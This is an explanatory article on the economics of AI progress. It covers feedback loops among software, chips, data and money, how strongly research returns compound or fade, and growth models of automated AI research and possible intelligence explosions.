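# How the drivers of AI progress interact: when gains compound and when one constraint limits them all

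## The drivers of AI progress and how they can combine

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve as engineers find better ways to design and train them, chip makers supply more computing power, companies collect more data, and customers and investors provide funding. Each of these areas is a driver of AI progress, meaning that advances in it make AI more capable. The drivers depend on one another. For example, a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own, runs on chips paid for partly by selling access to earlier models.

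Links like these can make gains compound, with progress in one driver speeding up progress in others, which then speed up the first. They can also make one scarce input a bottleneck, so that more of everything else adds little. The outcome depends on how strongly each driver responds to the others and how easily one input can replace another, both of which economists have ways to measure.

### The drivers and their links

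| Driver | What it is | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures and training methods | The design of a model and the procedures that fit it to data | Ideas from human or AI researchers, and computing power to test them |
| Agents | Software that lets a model plan, use tools and carry a task through many steps | A capable model, and computing power for every step |
| Automated AI research | Agents that write code, run experiments and propose methods in place of AI researchers | Reliable agents, and chips for both the agents and their experiments |
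| Chips | The processors that train and run models | Money, engineering work, and physical labour to build and run factories |
| Data | Text, images, recorded actions and practice tasks from which models learn | Money to collect it, models to filter or generate it, robots to record physical work |
| Money | Revenue and investment | AI products that sell, or that investors expect to sell |
| Robots | Machines that do physical work under the control of AI | Capable models, chips, factories, and data about physical actions |

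The needs in the right-hand column form feedback loops, in which a system's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. The shortest loop is in software, where better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models help to find the next improvements to the algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) draws this loop as a diagram with arrows between variables. It measures algorithms by their efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. As one indication of the pace, the paper reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That works out to a halving about every nine months.

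In the software loop, laboratories use some computing power to train the final model, some for trial runs and tests (experimental compute), and some to run finished models, including any agents that do research (inference compute). Efficiency multiplies physical computing power, so researchers often combine the two as effective compute. Ten times the chips and three times the efficiency give thirty times the effective compute.

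In another loop, more capable AI raises output, which pays for more chips and data, which in turn raise capabilities again. "Output" here can mean a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue, and Cunningham and colleagues think the company-level loop is clearly under way already.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds two loops in hardware. In one, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor firms, and the better chips then train better AI. In the other, robots mine the materials and build and operate the chip factories, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality. Forethought estimated that training a new leading model takes about three months, bringing a new chip design into factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. These delays largely set the generation time, the time one full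 trip around a loop takes, so a strong loop can still be slow. The estimates are rough, and Forethought expects that AI could shorten the delays.

### Measuring the strength of a link

The arithmetic of feedback depends on the difference between a stock and a flow. A stock is a level at one moment, such as the efficiency of today's training software, and a flow is the amount added to it over a period. Suppose efficiency stands at 100 and researchers add 10 this year, which is 10% growth. If they add 10 again next year, growth falls to about 9%, because they are adding to 110. To keep growth at 10%, the flow has to rise with the stock, to 11 next year and 12.1 the year after.

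A production function gives the output for every combination of inputs, such as how much research a given number of researchers can produce with a given amount of experimental compute. The elasticity of output with respect to an input is the percentage change in output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If output equals an input raised to the power 0.5, the elasticity is 0.5 at every level of the input, and doubling the input raises output by about 41%.

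Elasticities multiply along a chain, so a single unresponsive step is enough to make the whole loop weak. In an invented example, 1% better algorithms raise capabilities by 0.8%, and 1% higher capabilities raise the flow of new improvements by 0.5%, so 1% better algorithms raise that flow by 0.4% through this route.

An elasticity describes the effect of a small change in one input. The effect of a large change also depends on whether one input can replace another. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers (L) and 100 units of experimental compute (E), and its output could follow one of three rules. If the inputs multiply, output is the square root of L × E. If they must match, like left and right shoes, output is the smaller of L and E. An intermediate rule sets output at 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/E).

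| Researchers | Compute | Output if inputs multiply (σ = 1) | Output under the intermediate rule (σ = 0.5) | Output if inputs must match (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 141 | 133 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 198 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces another. Formally, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. A shoemaker makes as many left shoes as right ones whatever each costs, so σ is 0. When σ is above 1, output no longer depends on the scarce input, because the plentiful one can replace it.

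With σ at 0.5, ten thousand researchers produce barely twice as much as one hundred, and no number of researchers could lift output above 200 while compute stays at 100. The elasticity of output with respect to researchers also falls as researchers are added. At the start, 1% more researchers adds 0.5% to output, but at ten thousand researchers it adds only about 0.01%. An elasticity measured while the inputs were in balance would therefore overstate the effect of adding a very large number of cheap AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues describe as inconclusive the existing attempt to estimate σ for labour and experimental compute in AI research.

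The economist Charles I. Jones gives a more familiar example of such a limit in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). People today have 100 million times more transistors on their desktop computers than people had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what the computer should calculate.

### Slowing, steady and accelerating growth

Successive doubling times show which kind of growth is occurring. In sub-exponential growth, each doubling takes longer than the one before. For example, software whose efficiency starts at 100 and gains 10 every year takes ten years to reach 200 and another twenty to reach 400. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Even a doubling every nine months is not acceleration in the sense used here, because the growth rate stays constant.

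In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. Whether the quantity becomes infinite in finite time depends on how quickly the doubling times shrink. If the doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5, and so on, the intervals add up to 24 months, so the quantity would double infinitely many times within two years. If the nth doubling instead takes 12/n months (12, then 6, then 4, then 3), the intervals still shrink towards zero, but their sum has no upper limit, and the quantity stays finite at every date. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) use "Type II growth explosion" for output that becomes infinite in finite time, and "Type I" for growth rates that rise without bound but remain finite at any moment. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so in practice a Type II result means that growth speeds up until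 something outside the equations stops it.

### From Good's argument to models of research

The best-known early argument that AI could speed up its own development comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

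Good's argument supports the loop but doesn't establish how fast it would run. If the first machine improved on human designs by 10 units, its successor by 5 more, the next by 2.5 and so on, each machine would be better than the last, but the total gain would never exceed 20 units. Cunningham and colleagues similarly object that an explosion may not follow if improvements become harder to find or some other input runs short. Good saw money as such an input. He guessed that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would spend that much before the machine existed. He also expected that by about 1980 the achievements of people working very closely with machines would encourage large grants for further development, an early description of the loop through money.

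Research on economic growth provided a way to quantify the loop's rate. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that a larger research effort should bring a higher growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this. In his modified model, research still produces growth, but the long-run rate depends on quantities set outside the model, such as population growth. In a simple version of the equation, the yearly flow of new ideas equals L × A^φ, where L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, and φ (phi) expresses how much that stock helps or hinders further discovery. With φ at 0.5, a stock four times as large only doubles the flow, so the growth rate halves unless the number of researchers doubles. Existing ideas still help research at this value of φ, but the loop cannot sustain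 even steady growth unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

Aghion and colleagues include both automation and bottlenecks in one version of this model. They split research into many tasks, let machines take over a share of them, and set σ between tasks below 1, so that the scarcest contribution limits the total. If machines take over some tasks once and then stop, and φ is below 1, the level of technology rises but its long-run growth rate doesn't change, because researchers still have to do the rest. If machines instead keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, a fixed number of people can concentrate on fewer and fewer of them, which sustains growth that would otherwise fade. Once machines do every task, the equations produce a Type II explosion for any φ above zero, so the last few human tasks matter more for long-run growth in this model than all the tasks automated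 before them.

### Feedback, full automation and self-sustaining acceleration

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for different claims. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement. In 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserved it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Others define it by accelerating progress, whether or not people still take part. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase and define each claim separately.

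The weakest claim is that a feedback loop exists, meaning that a system's outputs later serve as its inputs. That is arguably true of most technologies and has long been true of AI, but it implies little about the speed of progress. Technology has helped produce further technology throughout the industrial era, yet according to Jones, US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years.

Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" as AI's ability to make, by itself and at equal cost, technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. They distinguish this from actual automation, because regulation or slow adoption could keep people in jobs that AI could do.

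Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems are enough to raise the growth rate of AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. This requires the flow of improvements to rise by more than 1% when the stock rises by 1% and those inputs stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in a strict sense, for the more extreme case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time.

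Neither full automation nor self-sustaining acceleration guarantees the other. Progress at a laboratory staffed entirely by AI could slow down if each improvement were much harder to find than the last, or if experiments had to wait for chips. Conversely, Aghion and colleagues show that growth in their model can explode while humans still do some tasks, if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) equals 1. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback loop in present-day AI is getting stronger but is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

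Whether an acceleration counts as self-sustaining also depends on which inputs count as "outside". If a company speeds up its research by buying more chips with investors' money, the chips are an outside input in a model of the software loop alone, and the acceleration is not self-sustaining. If the company pays for the chips from sales of its AI, the same purchase is inside the loop in a model that includes revenue. Two analysts can therefore agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether its acceleration is self-sustaining. They can also disagree about what is accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic efficiency and the narrow skills that help to improve it could accelerate while the broader abilities that matter to the rest of the economy advance at their old pace.

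## When a single feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

Better AI adds to the research effort that improves AI, but the remaining improvements become harder to find. The loop speeds up if the added effort outweighs the added difficulty. Jones's 1995 growth model includes both effects, and economists now use it to work out which is stronger.

### Jones's equation

In its full form, the equation is:

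rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software, and L is research effort. δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating.

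The exponent β (beta) expresses how much harder ideas become to find as the technology advances. It replaces the φ of the simpler version, which equals 1 − β. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate. Growth stays steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research effort supports λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is the returns to research, r. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2.

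So far the researchers are people, and better software doesn't create more of them. Now suppose that AI does all the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the substitution that recent models make. The quantity of AI labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency (L = C × A), because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate becomes:

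growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If compute (C) stays fixed, only efficiency changes, and growth speeds up when λ is larger than β (r above 1). When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is below 1, growth slows down even though the amount of AI labour keeps rising.

In the table below, β is 1, compute stays fixed and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, which is 0.87 times at r = 1.2 and 1.15 times at r = 0.8.

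| Doubling of efficiency | Months at r = 0.8 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 13.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
| Third | 15.8 | 12 | 9.1 |
| Tenth | 41.8 | 12 | 3.4 |
| All ten together (about a thousandfold gain) | 242 | 120 | 70 |

The three columns are hard to tell apart in the first two years, but a thousandfold gain takes about 20 years in one and less than six in another.

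Setting β to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but when r = 1.2 it makes λ 1.2, and Jones's model normally limits λ to 1 or less. With the more realistic values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before (12, 11.2, 10.4 months). So r determines whether growth speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply.

Human population growth is a past example of a feedback loop that sped up. According to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), the population doubled five times between the year 0 and 2000, from about 200 million to 6.4 billion, and the doublings took roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they found better ways to farm it. Forethought expects any such acceleration to be one part of an S-curve, because r eventually falls below 1 as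 a system approaches physical limits.

### The core loop

Jones's equation with AI labour treats an AI researcher as a fixed amount of work that becomes cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues instead include the AI's capabilities. They use "core feedback loop" for the software loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI improves the algorithms. The loop's strength is the product of the elasticities of these two effects.

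The algorithms that researchers have already found also affect how hard the next ones are to find, which creates a direct loop. In Jones's equation, this loop's elasticity is 1 − β. Separate loops add up, so efficiency accelerates by itself when the direct loop's elasticity plus the product of the elasticities along the core loop exceeds 1.

In the earlier invented example, the core loop contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the direct elasticity is also 0.4, the total is 0.8, and growth fades. If AI then becomes more useful in research, and the link from capabilities to new improvements strengthens from 0.5 to 0.8, the core loop contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The total rises to 1.04 and growth starts to accelerate, even though the algorithms are no easier to improve than before. Loops through chips and revenue would add further terms.

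Put another way, progress accelerates if r times the response of research effort to AI capabilities times the response of capabilities to efficiency is more than 1. If the two responses multiply to only 0.5, r has to exceed 2. An estimate of r above 1 therefore implies acceleration only if doubling efficiency also doubles effective research effort, as it does when AI does all the research and compute stays fixed.

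Any of these elasticities can change. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels run at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, researchers can at most double that efficiency, so a loop that depended on kernels alone would soon fade, even if it started strong.

### Estimates of r for software

The simplest estimate of r divides the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) apply this to the US economy. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research inputs by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. Software appears to respond better to research, but according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, detailed records of software progress over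 time are rare.

Chess is one such exception. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program that its developers updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. They used data on how much stronger the program becomes when it runs faster to equate a doubling of efficiency with a gain of about 100 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating for chess players. They estimated r at 0.83, so a loop with this value would fade.

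For r, Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.4 for the efficiency of training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It also cites 1.1 for linear programming, a method of finding the best allocation of limited resources, and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be met. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Their ranges include values above and below 1. For computer vision, the 90% interval ran from 0.82 to 2.42.

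Cunningham and colleagues estimated r at about 1 for frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models. They started from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and assumed that research effort also triples. They based that assumption on data showing that staff numbers had grown two- to threefold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips, their proxy for experimental compute, had grown about 3.3-fold.

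Other estimates they list would give a different r. One estimate for the whole development process has efficiency growing tenfold a year, which gives an r of about 2.1. An estimate for the initial training stage at frontier scale has it growing 2.5-fold, which gives about 0.8. Research effort may also have started growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If so, recent data would give a lower r unless efficiency growth had sped up as well.

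Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combined evidence of this kind into an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. According to Forethought, they raised the efficiency-based figures because software research also produces new abilities, and lowered them for reasons such as limited compute for experiments. With λ at 0.6, each doubling would take 87% longer than the last at the low end of their range and 26% less time at the high end. A LessWrong commenter worried that the formal presentation would mislead readers into thinking the estimates narrow the forecast a lot, which is a fair objection given how wide the range is. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop alone would sustain acceleration at about 50%, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

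### Why the estimates may not transfer

Estimates from narrow domains measure how much less computing a program needs for the same result. But a better language model may also do research tasks that its predecessor couldn't do at all, while a faster chess program still only plays chess. This is a reason to think r is higher for AI as a whole than these estimates. Ord points out that a model of efficiency alone describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, not in intelligence, and he treats such a model as something of a lower bound.

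Other problems could make the historical estimate of r too high. In the past, experimental compute grew along with the number of researchers. Erdil and colleagues warn that an analysis that counts only people can miss what the additional compute contributed. In a loop where AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, that contribution would no longer grow, so the relevant r would be lower. Some improvements also work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the initial training stage improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A laboratory that couldn't enlarge its training runs might therefore gain less from new algorithms than the record suggests.

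The choice of whom to count as a researcher can change the estimate of r as much as the choice of domain. For a chess program, the research effort could be the few people who work on leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group often grows much faster because it starts from a small base. Suppose software efficiency triples each year. If the narrow group also triples, r is 1, but if the wider field grows by 50% a year, using that field instead gives an r of 2.7.

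More data don't necessarily settle these questions. Erdil and colleagues calculate that US productivity and the number of researchers rose together so closely that 67 years of data hold only about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The ratio r is easier to estimate, but only if we assume that research effort drives productivity. Erdil and colleagues couldn't statistically rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that measured research effort has no effect on productivity.

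### Generation time

At r = 1.2, the doubling times in the table would total about 93 months even if the doublings continued forever, so the equation implies infinite efficiency in under eight years. Few if any researchers take that literally. Ord argues that the result depends on two questionable assumptions, even as a description of growth before it reaches its limits.

Whether A reaches infinity in finite time depends partly on the mathematical form of the equation. In Jones's equation with AI labour, the rate of improvement is proportional to a power of A, and any power above 1 leads to infinity in finite time. Ord instead considers a rate proportional to A × log(A). This could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. The growth rate then rises in proportion to the number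 of doublings so far, much as in the earlier example where the nth doubling takes 12/n months. A grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date.

The other assumption is that improvements feed back at once. In practice, each loop takes time, because developers must finish an improved model before it can help build the next one. Ord shows that if this generation time is fixed, only a finite number of loops fit into any finite period. Each loop adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite in that period, however fast the steps grow.

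For example, suppose A starts at 1 and each three-month generation adds A². A rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 over one year. If the same feedback acted continuously, A would become infinite after three months.

Ord proves that A can grow to infinity in finite time only if generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and A keeps growing without limit. Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the times add up to infinity, so A remains finite at every date even if each generation multiplies it by an enormous and rising factor. If the nth generation takes 1/2^n years, all the generations fit into one year, and A reaches infinity within that year even if each generation adds only 1 unit.

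An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) meets both requirements. He imagined AI taking over the work of doubling computer speeds. If the first doubling took two years, the AI would then run twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in half a year, and so on. Computer speeds would become infinite after four years.

Researchers disagree about how far generation times could shrink. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* says that training each new generation of AI could take months, but that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient. Developers could therefore keep shortening them, and progress could keep accelerating. Ord accepts that this could go on for a while but expects training time to reach a minimum. Some loops can take only seconds, as when an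 agent redesigns its own scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions. But this changes only a small part of the system, and Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

A minimum time per model generation matters well before growth approaches infinity. At r = 1.2, the eleventh doubling in the table would take three months, which is also Forethought's rough estimate for training a new leading model. If improvements take effect only through a full training run, faster growth after that point requires either more than a doubling per generation or shorter training. Using efficiency gains to shorten training means giving up the more capable model they could have produced in the original time.

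Ord thinks it is plausible that each generation would eventually improve A by a fixed percentage in a fixed minimum time. In that case, growth would accelerate while AI took over the research and shortened the loop, then become exponential at a much faster rate than before, and finally level off. If automation made AI research ten times faster and changed nothing else, a decade of progress at the human pace would take one year.

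Rising growth rates over a few months can't show how a feedback loop will develop. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, it would grow faster than exponentially but would not reach infinity in finite time. Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times, particularly for the main stages of training.

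The choice of measure also matters. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Ord notes that the time horizon could in principle become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in METR's tests. The model might still lack other abilities, such as creativity or learning efficiently from few examples.

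### Limits on parallel research

Jones's equation allows for duplicated effort through λ, but sets no limit on how fast a large enough group of researchers could work. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, completing a decade of work in less than a day. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

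AI research has similar constraints. Some training calculations must wait for earlier ones, so more chips let more experiments run at once but don't make each one finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also need to avoid duplicating plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". In his model, useful research effort equals whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. One of his examples of the technology is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate several AI agents.

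The outcome then depends on how quickly this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the loop still accelerates if and only if r exceeds 1. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows, but faster than the technology they are working on, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

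With this additional condition, an r below 1 still means that a software loop with fixed inputs won't explode, but an r above 1 no longer establishes that it will. History provides little evidence about the condition if, as Trammell thinks, a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of using them together.

AI researchers could be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records immediately. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many can work together, but not to remove the limit on that number. Identical copies tend to share biases, although developers may learn to make them more varied. AI researchers can also become more intelligent, which could speed up research even if adding more of them no longer helped.

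Trammell proposes an experiment to measure the limit directly. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. The results would show the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

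## How feedback loops in software, chips and the economy add up

With a fixed stock of chips, estimates of the returns to research (r) in software range from below 1 to above 1, so the software loop might fade if it ran alone. But AI can also help design better chips, and income from AI can pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these links as an innovation network, in which progress in one research sector makes research in the others more productive. The paper defines explosive growth as growth that is faster than exponential.

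Advances in one technology have long helped improve others. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of engineers using better computer chips to run better tools for designing chips. AI may differ from earlier technologies in how much of the work it does. As it takes over more research tasks, each advance in software speeds up a larger part of the process.

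### Software and chips as a pair

The simplest network has two technologies, software (S) and chips (H, for hardware). Leaving out constants, their growth rates are:

growth rate of S = S^(−βS) × H^(φS)

growth rate of H = H^(−βH) × S^(φH)

As before, β expresses how much harder progress becomes as a technology advances. The symbol φ now stands for a spillover, the help that research in one sector gets from progress in the other. (In the simple version of Jones's equation, φ described the effect of a technology on its own further progress.)

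Growth explodes if φS × φH is larger than βS × βH. Suppose βS is 1, βH is 0.2, and the spillovers φS and φH are both 0.5. Without the spillovers, each doubling of software would halve its growth rate, and each doubling of chip technology would cut its growth rate by 13%. With them, both technologies can speed up, because φS × φH is 0.25 and βS × βH is only 0.2.

Suppose software improves by 4.5% in a year and chips by 10%. The table shows the approximate relative effect on each growth rate.

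| | Software | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement this year | 4.5% | 10% |
| Effect of its own progress on its growth rate | −4.5% | −2% |
| Effect of the other technology's progress | +5% | +2.25% |
| Net change in the growth rate | +0.5% | +0.25% |

Chips improve quickly, and further gains get harder only slowly, so progress in chips can speed up progress in software. Software depends heavily on this spillover, while the spillover from software to chips slightly more than offsets the slowdown in chip progress. If both spillovers were 0.4 instead of 0.5, their product would fall from 0.25 to 0.16, and growth would fade.

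The acceleration in this example is very weak. The two growth rates settle into a fixed ratio, and each doubling of chip technology then multiplies both by only about 1.023. If chip technology starts out growing at 10% a year, the equations take roughly 300 years to reach infinity. A network can therefore pass the test for explosive growth without growing dramatically faster for a very long time.

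### Output that pays for more machines

The other loop in the model is economic. People invest part of the economy's output in machines, including computers, and the machines raise output.

This loop weakens over time as long as production needs human workers. In a common textbook model, output equals K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers. Doubling the machines raises output by only 32%, because the same workers now have twice as many machines each. If people invest a constant share of output, they also add new machines 32% faster, but the stock has doubled, so its growth rate falls by about a third.

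More workers would solve the problem, but an economy can't manufacture them. For much of history, higher output led to a larger population, but in rich countries it no longer does. An economy can manufacture machines, so when a machine replaces a worker, an input that stayed fixed becomes one that grows with output.

If machines took over half of the workers' tasks in the textbook example, the exponent on machines would rise from 0.4 to 0.7, and doubling the machines would raise output by 62%. If machines took over all the tasks, doubling them would double output, and growth would continue at a steady rate without any new technology. Any improvement in the machines would then make growth accelerate.

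Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economic theory of AI that can do essentially all work, consider this a robust result. Automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would greatly raise the growth rate. Automating research would speed up this increase but might not be enough to cause it. The network model includes both kinds of automation, and the same computers can run AI workers in factories and offices or AI researchers in laboratories.

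### The condition for the whole network

AI has taken over only part of the work in most sectors. The automation share (f) is the fraction of a sector's tasks that AI can perform. The baseline model combines tasks multiplicatively, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, so if AI does 20% of a sector's tasks, 1% more AI labour raises the sector's total effort by 0.2%.

The amount of AI labour depends on the efficiency of software, the quality of chips and the number of machines. A 1% increase in any of them increases AI labour by 1%. Growth explodes if 1% of extra AI labour eventually produces more than 1% of further AI labour, added up across all the sectors, because each round then adds more than the last.

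With the values that Davidson and colleagues chose, growth explodes if:

1 × fS + 5 × fH + 0.53 × fA + 1 × fY > 1

| Sector | Symbol | Weight | How it adds to AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | fS | 1 | The same chips can run more AI workers |
| Chip research | fH | 5 | Each chip performs more calculations for its price |
| Research in the rest of the economy | fA | 0.53 | Higher productivity raises output, which pays for more machines |
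| Production of goods and services | fY | 1 | AI workers raise output, which pays for more machines |

The weights on software and chip research are values of r, which equals λ/β. Since λ is 1 here, the β values of 1 and 0.2 in the example with two technologies give weights of 1 and 5.

The weight of 0.53 combines the r for productivity itself with the effect of extra machines. In the textbook economy above, 1% higher productivity eventually raises output by about 1.7%, because the extra output pays for more machines. On that assumption, 0.53 corresponds to an r of about 0.32 for productivity alone, close to the 0.27 that Erdil and colleagues found for the US economy.

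The condition can be worked out for any combination of automation shares:

| Work done by AI | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All software research and nothing else | 1 | 1.00 |
| 80% of software research, 5% of each other sector | 0.80 + 0.25 + 0.03 + 0.05 | 1.13 |
| 13% of every sector | 0.13 × 7.53 | 0.98 |

In the first case, growth is exponential but doesn't accelerate, because it accelerates only if the total is more than 1. In the second, growth explodes even though people still do a fifth of software research and nearly all the work elsewhere. The third case falls just short of explosive growth. If automation is equal everywhere, the threshold is 13.3%.

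Chip research has by far the largest weight because, historically, each doubling of research has improved chips much more than software. Chips are no more useful to AI than software is, since a 1% improvement in either adds the same amount of AI labour. Automating 5% of chip research contributes 0.25 to the total, as much as automating 25% of software research.

### From the condition to a date

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation to find out how soon growth would become infinite in the equations, which they call a singularity. If AI did all software research and 5% of the work in each other sector, this would happen within six years. If AI did the same share of the work everywhere, it would take about 16 years at 15% and about 9 years at 20%. (The paper's running text swaps the last two figures, but its figure caption has them in the order that makes sense.)

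A higher total in the condition can come with a later singularity. The total is about 1.33 when AI does all software research and 5% of the rest, and 1.51 when AI does 20% of everything, yet the first case reaches the singularity sooner. The equations suggest why: when AI does all software research and r is 1, better software doesn't lower software's growth rate, so every improvement in chips or machines raises it. When AI does only 20%, each doubling of software cuts software's growth rate by 43%, so the acceleration has to come mainly from chips and machines.

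Both the condition and the dates depend on estimates of r that the paper borrowed from other fields, since nobody has measured r reliably for frontier AI research. The next table shows how the result changes with the 0.83 found for the chess program Stockfish, with the 0.4 at the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range for software, and if the weight on chips falls to 1.

| Weight on software | Weight on chips | Total if AI does all software research and 5% of the rest | Equal automation share needed for acceleration |
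|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.33 | 13.3% |
| 0.83 | 5 | 1.16 | 13.6% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.73 | 14.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.13 | 28.3% |
| 0.83 | 1 | 0.96 | 29.8% |

The six-year scenario depends mainly on the weight for software. If r is 0.4, growth slows even with full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere. If automation spreads evenly, the estimate for chips matters much more, and lowering it from 5 to 1 roughly doubles the automation share needed.

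The investment rates in the simulation are unrealistic. The share of output invested doesn't appear in the condition, because a constant share produces the same kind of growth whether it is large or small. But a larger share makes machines accumulate faster, which brings the singularity sooner. Just before a singularity, the stock of machines would also have to double in weeks and then days, while a new chip factory now takes years to build.

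Delays in each loop raise a similar problem, because growth can't become infinite in finite time if every generation takes at least some minimum time. For chips, Ord points to limits on how quickly manufacturers can produce a new generation, especially one that needs a new method. Designing a chip has typically taken 18 to 24 months, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese analysis of companies that apply AI to chip design. At that pace, only three or four design cycles fit into six years, so the literal six-year result requires either much shorter cycles or very large software gains in the meantime.

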